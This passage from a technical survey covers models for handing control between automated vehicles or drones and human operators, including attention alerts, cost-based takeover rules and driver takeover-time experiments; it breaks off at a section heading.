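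Between a fixed probability for every road and complete freedom, Feng and colleagues propose what they call an admissible operating region. This is a set of probability distributions that the operator's choices may follow. Suppose that three roads, X, Y and Z, add 60, 120 and 600 time units to a mission, and that training records show three operators with different habits:

| Assumption about the operator | Worst expected delay |
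|---|---|
| Always X 60%, Y 30%, Z 10% | 132 |
| Any mixture of 60/30/10, 50/30/20 and 70/20/10 | 186 |
| Anything at all | 600 |

In the middle row, performance is somewhat lower, but the guarantee still holds if the operator takes road Z twice as often as expected. The worst case is always at a corner of the region, and here that corner is the operator with the 50/30/20 habit. Researchers can then check whether real operators behave like that and shrink the region if they don't, which would focus the expensive work of observing people on the behaviour that most affects the result. The same researchers later studied drone missions in *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016).

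### Asking for attention before it is needed

The drone in these models can't change how alert its operator is. An earlier paper, *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014), lets the software request more or less attention. It uses separate Markov models for the machine under software control, the machine under human control, and the human's attention. The person responds to a request with some probability, and can take control only when sufficiently attentive. A solver then trades off the chance of completing the task against the human effort required.

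In their simplest example, a robot arm has to put a small object and a large one into a box:

| Object | Success per attempt, software | Success per attempt, human | Average attempts the human saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 85% | 95% | 0.12 |
| Large | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |

The last column follows from the other two and largely explains the policy. When finishing quickly has 80% of the weight and saving effort has 20%, the arm requests attention at the start, and an attentive operator picks up the large object. Once only the small object is left, an operator who is still attentive tries to pick it up, but the software already requests less attention. If the attempt fails and the operator's attention has dropped, the arm continues without the operator.

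This resembles a well-designed handover more than an alarm that sounds only when the car needs its driver, because the machine prepares the person for a takeover that may not happen. The solver calculates whether the preparation is worth the effort.

Fu and Topcu acknowledge two weaknesses. They assume that someone has already supplied the attention model, and that the human performs equally well in every state that permits a takeover. In their model, a bored operator who has just looked up steers as well as a fresh one. In the drone model, fatigue lowers performance, but the machine can't request the operator's attention. A model of a Level 3 car would need both attention requests and varying performance, because requests affect how alert the driver is, and alertness affects how well the driver takes over.

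### Safe-SCAD and the price of a warning

Safe-SCAD, a research project on shared control in automated cars, applied these ideas to Level 3 drivers. Drivers may not be ready to take over if the car rarely warns them, but constant warnings will irritate them. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, look for controllers that balance risk, nuisance and progress over a whole journey. Risk depends on the driver's attentiveness and the car's speed, nuisance on which alerts are on, and progress on speed alone.

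Sensors track the driver's eyes, heart rate and sweating. A neural network called DeepTake uses these signals to predict how the driver would respond to a transition demand, and the software then classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. In the worked example, the controller can choose between two speeds and switch on two alerts, separately or together.

The model is a continuous-time Markov chain. It has no clock ticks, and each transition has a rate, which is how often it happens per unit of time. If a state has one way out, with rate $r$, the probability of leaving it within time $t$ is

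$$1 - e^{-rt},$$

and the average wait is $1/r$. Suppose drivers stay attentive for ten minutes on average. The rate is then 0.1 per minute, and the chance that a driver's attention drifts within the next five minutes is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or about 39%.

The controller acts whenever the driver's level of attentiveness changes. While the driver is less than fully attentive, a timer also activates it at intervals, so that it can try something else if the last alert didn't work. When the driver is attentive, it always switches the alerts off and returns to normal speed. Otherwise it may choose any combination of alerts and speed. With two alerts and two speeds there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations. The choice may depend on which of the two lower levels the driver is in and on the combination already in use, which gives $2 \times 8 = 16$ situations. With eight options in each, the number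 of possible controllers is

$$8^{16} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}.$$

There are too many possible controllers to check one by one, so Calinescu and colleagues used EvoChecker, a program that searches for good ones with a genetic algorithm. It keeps the better candidates, combines and alters them, and repeats. A probabilistic model checker calculates each candidate's expected risk, nuisance and progress. For a four-hour drive, the search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer.

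The result is a set of controllers, each with a different trade-off, and a carmaker still has to pick one. The three values for each controller come from an exact analysis of the model, but better controllers may exist because the genetic algorithm only samples the possibilities.

Two assumptions about the driver are more doubtful than the search. The chain doesn't record how long the driver has been on the road, so with the same alerts and speed, a driver's attention is no more likely to drift in the fourth hour than in the first. A task counter like the one in the drone model would fix this. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the timing data needed to set the rates are available from published studies, new experiments or recorders in customers' cars. Yet they report that existing experiments contain little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive, which determines one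 of the rates the model needs most.

### When the car misreads its driver

The 2021 model also gives the controller the driver's true level of attentiveness. A real controller has only a neural network's estimate, based on sensor data. Suppose a driver is inattentive 10% of the time and the network is right 90% of the time, whether the driver is attentive or not. Out of 100 readings, the network would correctly flag 9 of the 10 inattentive ones, but it would also flag 9 of the 90 attentive ones. Half of the alerts would go to a driver who was paying attention.

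*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) includes these errors in the model. Its method, DeepDECS, first runs the network on test data and counts how often it mistakes each true state for each of the others, with separate counts for readings that pass or fail certain checks. These checks can include whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8 and whether its answer stays the same under small changes to the sensor data. The solver then builds a controller that can react differently to the same reading depending on the check results. If readings that pass were right 98% of the time in the example above, about 84% of the alerts they triggered would go to a driver who really was inattentive. The controller could then act at once on readings that pass and treat those that fail with more caution.

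Calinescu and colleagues tried this on a simulated driver-monitoring system with three kinds of alert: visual, audible and tactile. For a 45-minute trip, the requirements capped expected risk at 100 and expected nuisance at 6,000, in the model's own units. The confidence check brought the achievable trade-offs between risk and nuisance much closer to those possible with perfect readings of the driver. The other check helped less, and adding it to the first made hardly any difference. They also built controllers that treat every reading as correct. None of these was expected to meet both limits even on that assumption, and their actual results in the model differed considerably from the expected ones.

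They also prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because the test data show that it is wrong and the controller can do the opposite of what it suggests. A random check does no harm, since the controller can ignore it.

The proof depends on test data that represent the conditions in which the system will operate. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in snow. After such a change, the controller may break the limits it was meant to guarantee. The training and test data for driver monitoring both came from one driving-simulator study, so the test can't show how the network would handle someone in dark glasses on a real motorway at night.

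### Learning the operator model

A computer can learn the operator's states, so that the modeller doesn't have to choose them by hand. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) does this for a driver following another car in a single lane. The driver is a simulation written in ACT-R, like the one Eiras and colleagues used.

The learning program feeds the simulated driver sequences of gaps to the car ahead, each classed as one of four sizes, and records how the driver accelerates or brakes. If the driver would react identically to any further sequence after two different histories, the program merges those histories into one state. It then compares its model with the simulation on random sequences and adds detail wherever they disagree. Because it chooses which sequences to test, the program can reach rare, dangerous situations that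 ordinary driving records might not contain. The finished model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and gap size.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues then used Uppaal to build a controller with three modes. When there is no hazard, it accepts the driver's acceleration. When the gap or the time to collision falls below a warning threshold, it hints to the driver to look again. Below a lower threshold, it overrides the driver and brakes. The controller guarantees that the car never hits the one in front, provided the driver behaves like the learned model.

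That condition is hard to meet. The learned driver is deterministic, so the same history always produces the same reaction, and it imitates a single simulated person. The learning algorithm also recorded the mental rules the simulated driver applied, which no car can observe. Hajnorouzi and colleagues acknowledge that a real car would have to infer the driver's state from weak clues such as gaze. They propose running each new controller against the full simulation and feeding any failures back into the learning, but did not do this in the study. They also leave tests with human drivers for later. So far, the method shows that a computer can compress one model of a driver into a smaller one, which inherits every error in the original.

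Elfar, Zhu and colleagues used human data in their drone study, *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, in which an operator compares the drone's camera picture with a map to detect false GPS signals. They observed 36 people making 641 such comparisons, estimated the chances of success from people's ratings of paired images, and synthesised advice on which route to take and when to ask the operator. When they showed people images from the possible locations, those with enough time agreed that the recommended route was harder to confuse with the target, but those in a hurry showed no clear preference.

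### How much a wrong number matters

Feng and colleagues tested how their results change with different operators. Changing the fatigue numbers shifted the trade-off between time and restricted zones only slightly. Changing the accuracy of the camera work shifted it more, and changing the road choices shifted it most, and irregularly.

This ranking depends on the example. Three waypoints at 1.18 attempts each take about 3.5 camera tasks, so an operator with the standard threshold of ten would seldom tire unless the drone kept coming back. They also lowered accuracy as far as 0.2 at low workload and 0.1 at high workload, and an image then takes nearly seven attempts. On a long mission, or with a smaller range of accuracies, fatigue might well rank higher. The effect of the road choices is more worrying, because general research on attention and fatigue does not show which road an operator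 will prefer on a particular map.

A small version of the Safe-SCAD model shows how an error can spread to several guarantees. Suppose a driver's attention drifts after ten minutes on average, and an alert then sounds until the driver is attentive again. If attention drifts at rate $a$ and returns at rate $b$, the driver is inattentive for a fraction $a/(a+b)$ of the time in the long run.

| Average time to return after the alert starts | Share of time inattentive | Total in a four-hour drive |
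|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.8% | 11 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 16.7% | 40 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 33.3% | 80 minutes |

An engineer who assumes that drivers take 30 seconds to respond to the alert could prove that inattention stays below 15 minutes per drive on average. If drivers get used to the sound and take two minutes, the true average is 40 minutes. The alert also sounds for 40 minutes instead of 11, so both the risk limit and the nuisance limit are exceeded.

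One remedy is to give each rate a range and require the controller to work across the whole range, as the admissible regions do for road choices. Calinescu and colleagues listed this approach, called robust synthesis, as future work in 2021. They also suggested estimating the rates separately for each driver and updating the controller as the driver changes. But the typical error in a rate estimated from $n$ events is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its value, so an accuracy of 10% requires about 100 lapses. At one lapse every ten minutes, this takes roughly 17 hours of attentive driving, during which the driver's habits may change. For a rare event, such as a driver not responding to any alert, one person's records will probably never be enough.

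Neither remedy helps if the model has the wrong structure, like the handover model that left out sleeping drivers. If the camera operator failed on exactly the 15% of targets that were under cloud, first attempts would still succeed 85% of the time, as the drone model predicts, but every repeat attempt on a clouded target would also fail and the drone would circle it forever.

The harm from such errors depends on what the vehicle can do without the person. Safe-SCAD's designers accept an imperfect network because they intend it for cars that can stay safe by themselves and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, as UN Regulation 157 requires. If the operator model is wrong, such a car stops more often or annoys its driver more than its makers expected. The designers hope to extend the method to Level 2, where the driver has to catch the software's mistakes. If the model underestimates how long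 drivers stay inattentive at that level, it also underestimates how long nobody is supervising the car.

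## Calculating when a takeover is worth its cost

Taking over does not always help, even when the driver is able to do it. Putting down a phone and reading the traffic takes effort, the switch can go wrong, and the automation may already be driving well enough. A designer can use a fixed response time to work out how early to call the driver, and a fatigue model to estimate how well the driver is likely to perform. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds a penalty for switching and a chance that the switch fails. It then calculates, step by step, whether the person should override the automation, the two should agree on a handoff, or the automation should carry on.

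### Three options and what they cost

In Flip-Team, time runs in short steps, and at each step either the person or the automation is in control. While the automation is driving, each of them can act or stay idle:

| Person | Automation | Who drives next |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | Automation |
| Idle | Requests a handoff | Automation |
| Takes over | Idle | Person with probability $p$, otherwise automation |
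| Takes over | Requests a handoff | Person |

When the person is driving, control returns to the automation only if both agree.

The calculation uses four numbers. $d$ is the future cost with the automation driving minus the future cost with the person driving, so it is positive when the person would do better. $h$ is the person's cost of switching, such as the effort of turning back to the road, and $a$ is the automation's. $p$ is the probability that an override succeeds. If a person who is already driving counts as zero, the options cost:

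| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the automation on | $d$ |
| Override | $(1-p)\,d + h$ |
| Agreed handoff | $h + a$ |

(A request that the person ignores costs $d + a$, so it is never the best choice.)

An override beats keeping the automation on when $(1-p)d + h \leq d$, which simplifies to $d \geq h/p$. The fraction $h/p$ is the expected cost of trying until an override succeeds, since that takes $1/p$ attempts on average, each with cost $h$. An override beats an agreed handoff, which always works in this model, when $(1-p)d + h \leq h + a$, or $d \leq a/(1-p)$. Above that value, the expected cost of a failed override, $(1-p)d$, exceeds $a$, the automation's share of the cost of an agreed handoff.

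In their first example, Banik and Hovakimyan set $h = 0.35$ and $a = 0.2$. With $p = 0.8$, an override pays for $d$ between $0.35/0.8 = 0.4375$ and $0.2/0.2 = 1.0$, and an agreed handoff pays above that:

| $d$ | Keep | Override | Agreed handoff | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 | Keep |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.55 | Override |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Agreed handoff |

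As $p$ falls, the range for overrides shrinks from both ends. It disappears when the lower limit passes the upper one, so an override can be the best choice only if

$$\frac{h}{p} \leq \frac{a}{1-p}, \quad\text{or}\quad p \geq p^* = \frac{h}{h+a}.$$

Here $p^*$ is $0.35/0.55$, or about 0.636, and it depends only on the ratio of the two switching costs. If they are equal, an override has to work at least half the time to be worthwhile. If the automation's cost is tiny, an agreed handoff costs only slightly more than an override and is certain to work, so overriding is hardly ever worthwhile.

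An override is the best choice only when $p$ is above $p^*$ and $d$ falls inside the range. In a 40-step simulation with these costs, overrides first became the best choice at a $p$ of about 0.68. At $p = 0.9$, they were best in 32 of the 40 steps.

### A gap in the rule for unreliable overrides

Below $p^*$, the published conditions conflict. The proof compares both keeping the automation on and an agreed handoff with an override, but not with each other. It therefore allows keeping the automation on for $d$ up to $h/p$ and handing off for $d$ above $a/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.5$, these limits are 0.7 and 0.4, so both conditions hold for any $d$ between them.

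In the table of costs, keeping costs $d$ and an agreed handoff costs $h + a$, so below $p^*$ the handoff threshold is $h + a$, or 0.55 here, not $a/(1-p)$. This threshold doesn't depend on $p$ because neither option involves an override. A programmer who tested the published handoff condition first would hand over too early, at 0.4, and one who tested the condition for keeping first would wait too long, until 0.7. The less reliable the override, the larger the possible error. At $p = 0.1$ the two thresholds are 0.22 and 3.5. Above $p^*$ the published rule and the direct comparison agree.

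### Three seconds of lane keeping

In the lane-keeping example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a straight road, off the centre of its lane or pointing away from it. The simulated person corrects such errors more sharply than the automation, but the model assigns a higher penalty to having the person drive. Overrides succeed with probability 0.6.

| Who drives | Worst-case cost | Reduction |
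|---|---|---|
| Automation throughout | 270.19 | |
| Switching at fixed intervals | 230.20 | 14.8% |
| Person throughout | 222.54 | 17.64% |
| Flip-Team, automation driving first | 219.79 | 18.65% |
| Flip-Team, person driving first | 219.54 | 18.75% |

"Worst case" refers to the worst starting error of a given size, not the worst driver. Almost all of the 18.65% reduction comes from letting the person drive, since a person who drives throughout already achieves a 17.64% reduction. Flip-Team's cost is 1.2% lower than that person's.

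Any savings from Flip-Team in this example come from agreed handoffs, not overrides. The person's switching cost is twice the automation's, so $p^*$ is two-thirds, and at 0.6 the range for overrides is empty.

The simulation lasts three seconds, divided into 30 steps of a tenth of a second, and an agreed handoff takes one step. UN Regulation 157 normally gives a real driver at least ten seconds to take over. Neither simulated driver steers well. The published settings imply that both make the car swing from side to side, and that the swings shrink by only about a third over the three seconds.

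The model also assumes that every cost, including the cost of switching, grows with the square of the car's error. If the car is twice as far off course, $d$, $h$ and $a$ all quadruple, so the comparison between them doesn't change. A driver who should take over when the car is a metre off centre should therefore also take over when it is a centimetre off. The assumption makes the optimal policy easy to compute, but the effort of putting down a phone doesn't depend on where the car is in its lane. If $h$ were constant, the optimal policy would be to ignore small drifts and correct large ones, as sensible drivers do.

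A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), applies the same rule to a simulated drone that has to descend to a set altitude. Flip-Team's total cost is 40.5, which is 6% lower than with a person in control throughout (43.2) and 11% lower than with the automation in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which its results do not support.

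A simpler rule, which puts the person in control whenever the error exceeds a limit, did worst, at 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that it switches unnecessarily, but it averaged 0.92 switches per flight, compared with 1.8 for Flip-Team. They also describe the optimal policy as a continuous series of override attempts from the start of the flight. But $p$ is 0.3 and $p^*$ is 0.6 in the first nine steps, so by their theorem an override can't be the best choice in those steps.

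### When the driver has other goals

Flip-Team assumes that the person and the automation minimise the same total cost. A single calculation can then determine what both should do, and neither could lower the cost by deviating alone. Banik and Hovakimyan note that the shared cost makes the game equivalent to a Markov decision process with two decision-makers, and that partly conflicting goals would need different methods.

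Suppose the designers set $h = 0.35$, but the driver is halfway through a film and puts the cost of switching at 0.7. With $p = 0.8$, the designers expect an override once $d$ reaches 0.4375, but the driver doesn't think one is worthwhile until $d$ reaches 0.875. Between those values, the automation doesn't request a handoff because the designers left the override to the driver. The driver doesn't act, so the car stays under the worse of its two controllers. The UK Act's incentive to wait could widen this gap.

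Under the optimal policy, the driver overrides the car at certain steps. Even a driver who shares the car's goals needs a display or a warning to follow this policy if they can't calculate $d$. Banik and Hovakimyan leave for later work the case in which the driver and the car know different things.

The model also puts the uncertainty in an odd place for a car. Pressing the brake nearly always has some effect, although Regulation 157 lets a car disregard some inputs. Drivers are more likely to fail when the car asks them to take over, yet in Flip-Team an agreed handoff never fails. If it succeeded with probability $q$, it would cost $(1-q)d + h + a$ and beat keeping the automation on only when

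$$d \geq \frac{h+a}{q}.$$

At $q = 0.9$, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.61. For a sleeping driver, $q$ is zero, so no handoff is worth requesting, but the model does not include a minimal risk manoeuvre as an alternative.

### Forecasting a violation while driving

In traffic, $d$ depends on what people do over the next few seconds. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, forecast human behaviour while the system is running and measure how close the forecast comes to breaking a safety requirement. When a violation looks possible, their software adjusts the machine's own actions instead of calling a driver.

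The forecast comes from a recurrent neural network, a type of network suited to sequences. The software runs it 30 times on the same data and switches off a different random selection of its connections each time. The spread of the results gives a 95% range for every future moment. In the driving example, the requirement is that acceleration always stays between −6 and 6 m/s², which rules out hard braking and sharp acceleration. Suppose the forecast is:

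| Time ahead | Predicted acceleration (m/s²) | Margin above −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | −3 to −1 | 3 to 5 |
| 1.0 s | −5 to −3 | 1 to 3 |
| 1.5 s | −7 to −4 | −1 to 2 |

When a requirement must always hold, the smallest margin at any moment determines the overall margin. The monitor therefore takes the smallest lower bound and the smallest upper bound, which gives a range of −1 to 2 m/s². At worst the car brakes 1 m/s² too hard, and at best it has 2 m/s² to spare. A monitor that used only the average prediction would calculate −5.5 m/s² at the last moment and report no problem.

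A very wide range will contain almost any outcome, which makes it useless as a warning. Dong and colleagues therefore choose the network's settings with a score that also rewards correct predictions about the requirement. Their main test case is insulin control for people with type 1 diabetes, where the uncertainty comes from meals and the body's response to them. They measure success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed violations and false alarms. For simulated adults, the F1 score was 0.93 with settings chosen this way and 0.66 with settings chosen for accuracy alone.

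In the driving case, a car follows another on a straight road in the CARLA simulator. One network learned from a simulated cautious driver and another from an aggressive one. Each network predicts the next two seconds from the last three seconds of data. In the first two rows below, the baseline is a monitor that uses only the average prediction, and in the other rows it is the original vehicle controller.

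| Measure | Cautious, baseline | Cautious, new method | Aggressive, baseline | Aggressive, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning time | 0.13 s | 1.70 s | 0.45 s | 1.50 s |
| F1 score | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Average number of violations | 4.88 | 0.51 | 4.18 | 0.52 |
| Average distance to the car ahead | 14.5 m | 20.0 m | 12.6 m | 20.3 m |
| Average speed | 4.5 m/s | 4.4 m/s | 4.7 m/s | 4.4 m/s |

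The new method removes about nine-tenths of the violations with little loss of speed. But the requirement doesn't cover the distance to the car ahead. A car that hit the one in front while braking gently would satisfy it, and the adapted controller limits how hard the car can brake. The larger average distance is reassuring, but Dong and colleagues don't report the smallest distance. The cars were also moving at only about 16 km/h, and both drivers were computer programs.

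A warning of 1.7 seconds gives software time to ease off the accelerator, but a Level 3 driver could hardly use it. The warning can't be much longer because the forecast covers only two seconds. Forecasting ten seconds ahead would probably allow earlier warnings, but more of them would be false.

The diabetes results, from 30 virtual patients, show that earlier warnings can be less accurate. Average warning time for adults rose from about one minute to 23, and the F1 score also improved. For adolescents, warning time rose from 9 minutes to 23, but the F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. All three age groups spent more time in the healthy range, with children improving from 64% to 75%. The number of dangerous episodes fell significantly only among adults.

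Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021) combine forecasting and costs in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*. They use Bayesian forecasts, which the software updates as new data arrive, to decide when to change who is driving and when to give the driver an early warning. They too tested their method only in simulation.

### Checking a driver's commands before carrying them out

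Software can also forecast where the person's own commands will lead. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* treats a human driver as a controller that nobody can verify in advance, and adds a simple backup controller that can keep the vehicle safe from any state in a known region. The driver may leave this region as long as the software can find a sequence of the driver's commands that leads back into it. The software stores the latest such sequence. If the next commands fail this check, the software plays back the stored sequence and then gives control to the backup.

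In the test with a model race car, the car had to pass a mark 2.54 metres from the start at more than 2 m/s. The backup could only brake, so before the mark its safe region contained only states from which the car could still stop in time, and these never exceed 1.66 m/s. The car had to leave this region to pass the mark fast enough. The driver first sent commands that would achieve the required speed, then others that might not. The software rejected the second set and replayed the first, and the car passed the mark fast enough.

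This scheme suits human drivers poorly because the software needs the driver's next few commands in advance, which is why the test delayed each one. In the basic version, the driver never regains control after one failed check, although the paper also suggests returning control once the car is back in the safe region. In Flip-Team's terms, $p$ would be 1 for commands that pass the check and 0 for the rest, so an average over all commands would poorly predict whether the next override will work.

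### Planning a route around the need for help

Planning ahead to avoid a takeover may be the least disruptive option for the driver. In the architecture described in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a planner simulates the consequences of the car's decisions to find situations that the car can't reliably handle. It then searches for an alternative. If it finds one, the driver can continue with another activity, such as reading.

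Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, defines terms for such planning. A semi-autonomous system can work alone under some conditions but may need human help to finish its task. It is in a live state if it can still reach its goal, with help if necessary, and at a dead end if it can't. A Mars rover that stops and waits for instructions is in a live state until its battery runs out for good. A system is "strong" if it plans with human help in mind and always stays safe, even when people respond late or make mistakes. Otherwise it is "weak". By this definition, a car that can stop safely whenever its driver fails to respond is strong. Whether a system counts as strong always depends on a model of the person, and Zilberstein assumes that help comes eventually.

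*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) applies these ideas to a road map where the car can drive itself on only some roads. One model plans the route and the places where control should change hands. A second chooses the messages to the driver, based on the time left, the last message and noisy sensor readings of the driver's state. It is designed to get the driver's attention without causing too much annoyance, and it can abandon the transfer and have the car pull over. The first model uses the probability that a transfer will succeed to choose the route.

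Suppose one route takes 20 minutes but includes a road that only the driver can handle, while another takes 23 minutes and needs no help. If the transfer of control fails, the car pulls over and loses 15 minutes. With a 90% chance of a successful transfer, the first route takes 21.5 minutes on average, so the car should choose it. With a 70% chance, it takes 24.5 minutes, so the car should choose the second. The two routes are equal at 80%, before counting any burden on the driver. Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always pull over, which may not be true in a tunnel or on a road with no hard shoulder.

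These planners need to know in advance what the car can handle. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, have the car learn it from people's reactions. For each action in each situation, the planner chooses one of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand |
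| Supervised | Watches and overrides if necessary |
| Unsupervised | Nothing |

The planner chooses the permitted level of autonomy with the lowest combined cost of the journey and human effort. It also learns how often the person approves, rejects or overrides each action. It needs a person's permission to try a level that it isn't yet allowed to use.

In the driving example, a parked car or slow tractor blocks a single lane, and the automated car has to pass it in the oncoming lane. At first the car must ask before pulling out. Once it is in the oncoming lane, it can't safely stop and wait for an answer, so a person must either drive or supervise. With fewer than 60 human responses, most of them in the first 20 attempts, the car learned the lowest-cost level of human involvement for almost 90% of situations. It rarely or never encountered the others. By the end, it passed the obstacle unsupervised.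 A simulated delivery robot asked permission for 46% of its actions on its first run and for none by run 150, when a person performed 12.5% of the actions.

These results come from simulations, and Basich and colleagues leave tests with people in a real car for later. Their proof that the system settles on the right levels assumes that people respond consistently and that their habits eventually stop changing. They also define competence by what the person will allow, so the system counts as less competent under a nervous supervisor. Sometimes consistent reactions look random because the system can't detect the reason for them. For example, if a robot can push doors open but not pull them, and can't distinguish the two kinds, its supervisor's correct answers will seem arbitrary.

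Complacency is a bigger worry for cars. At the supervised level, the system treats the lack of an override as a sign that the action went well. A supervisor who has stopped watching doesn't override anything, so the system could learn from their inattention that it needs no supervision.

### Estimating the chance of success

Banik and Hovakimyan treat $p$ as known and say that in practice someone would have to estimate it. A wrong estimate can lead to a takeover that is worse than doing nothing. With their first set of costs and $d = 0.6$, an override that works 80% of the time has a cost of 0.47 and is the best option. If it actually works only half the time, its cost is 0.65, which is more than the 0.60 for leaving the automation on.

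The first difficulty is to decide what $p$ means. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, and attempts fail because of delays or because the software doesn't accept them. The companion paper uses the same equations but defines $p$ as the person's propensity to override. A more responsive brake pedal would raise the first, and boredom would lower the second. To estimate it, Banik and Hovakimyan repeat the task many times and calculate, for each step,

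$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{runs in which the person overrides}}{\text{runs in which the automation is driving and has not requested a handoff}}.$$

This doesn't distinguish a driver's willingness to intervene from the need to intervene. A driver who watches attentively while the car makes no mistakes never overrides it, so the estimate is zero, and the proposed rule in that case is to consider alerting the driver. A second version updates the estimate during a single drive by giving old observations less and less weight. If each tenth of a second without an override reduces the estimate by 10%, it falls from 0.7 to 0.03 in three seconds.

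Estimating the success rate of overrides, $p$, would require a record of every attempt, including those the software ignored. It would take about 700 attempts to distinguish a $p$ of 0.60 from a threshold of 0.636 with reasonable confidence.

Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues estimate separate response probabilities for different levels of attention in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*. Their car keeps driving and asks the person only to identify an object it can't recognise. In an online game, 39 people had four seconds to answer each question, and for part of the time they also had to solve arithmetic problems. The arithmetic slowed their answers by 364 milliseconds on average and reduced the share of correct ones by 7%. A practice question about the previous object, asked ten seconds earlier, made players 154 milliseconds faster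 when they were doing arithmetic but had no significant effect when they weren't.

Pant and colleagues used the data to fit a model in which attention is hidden and changes over time. In simulations with that model, a learned policy for asking practice questions raised the rate of correct answers by about 5.4%. Pressing a key to name an object is much easier than taking the wheel, so the numbers don't apply to takeovers. The experimenters could use the same method to study takeovers if they recorded those instead of keystrokes.

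Practice questions also show why $p$ may not be a fixed property of a driver. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) considers cars that talk with their drivers. In one example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready." The glance may show that the driver has understood the scene, or only that they did as asked. A model trained on drivers who looked up unprompted could classify the glance as readiness.

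Feng, who also worked on the forecasting method, recommends experiments that assign prompts at random and record when the car does not prompt the driver. Otherwise, prompts may seem to help only because the car issued them in easier situations or to more responsive drivers. Researchers should also test their predictions on new drivers and on kinds of prompting that were not in the training data, because a value of $p$ measured with a chime may be wrong for the same driver in a car that uses questions as prompts.

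## What takeover experiments show

Any model of a takeover needs a figure for the person's performance, such as a fixed response time or a probability of success. Most available figures come from experiments in which a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, lets the car drive, and reads or watches a film. After a few minutes the car issues a transition demand, perhaps because roadworks block the lane ahead. The experimenters record when the volunteer first steers or brakes, and how well the volunteer avoids the obstacle.

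### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reviews 100 articles on the subject. Experimenters usually count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The review cites an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds from an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled published results covering 520 takeover cases. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest is probably a special case. In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) trace an average of 19.8 seconds to an experiment in which the car counted down to the handover, so its drivers presumably saw no need to hurry.

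The review's examples suggest what makes drivers take over faster or slower. The rows below come from four experiments with different designs, so times can be compared only within a row.

| What changed | Average takeover time before | Average takeover time after |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse traffic to dense traffic (younger drivers) | 2.58 s | 3.52 s |
| No other task to a phone conversation (younger drivers, sparse traffic) | 2.58 s | 2.76 s |
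| Younger drivers to older drivers, all reading | 3.61 s | 4.33 s |
| Visual alert to a visual alert with sound and vibration (drivers watching a video) | 2.42 s | 1.95 s |
| Time budget of 3 s to a time budget of 7 s | 2.07 s | 2.98 s |

Dense traffic delayed drivers' takeovers much more than talking on the phone did. Age had a clear effect in the reading experiment, but in the traffic experiment older drivers took over about as quickly as younger ones. In general, drivers respond sooner when the situation is urgent and later when they have been doing something mentally demanding or holding a device.

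Drivers who have already experienced a takeover also respond about a second sooner than those who haven't, according to an estimate from the same meta-analysis cited in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020). Laboratory averages therefore probably overstate how quickly motorists respond, because volunteers may go through dozens of takeovers in an hour, while a motorist may go months without one.

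Researchers often give drivers a time budget of 7 seconds, but the budgets they recommend after their experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended budgets leave drivers 6 seconds after their first input. The review proposes that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. Drivers overreact or crash when they have too little time, and when they have far too much, the demand feels like a false alarm and they may ignore it.

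There is little evidence for the falling side of this curve. In eight of the eleven experiments the review lists, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer, so those experiments could not have found a budget that was too long. The best budget also depends on what counts as a good outcome. One team tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable because it wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. In another experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

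The review recommends that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In one experiment, four seconds was the smallest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports that drivers on a test track braked earlier when they received the takeover demand earlier, while each step of their response took about the same time either way.

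### Why the average is a poor response time

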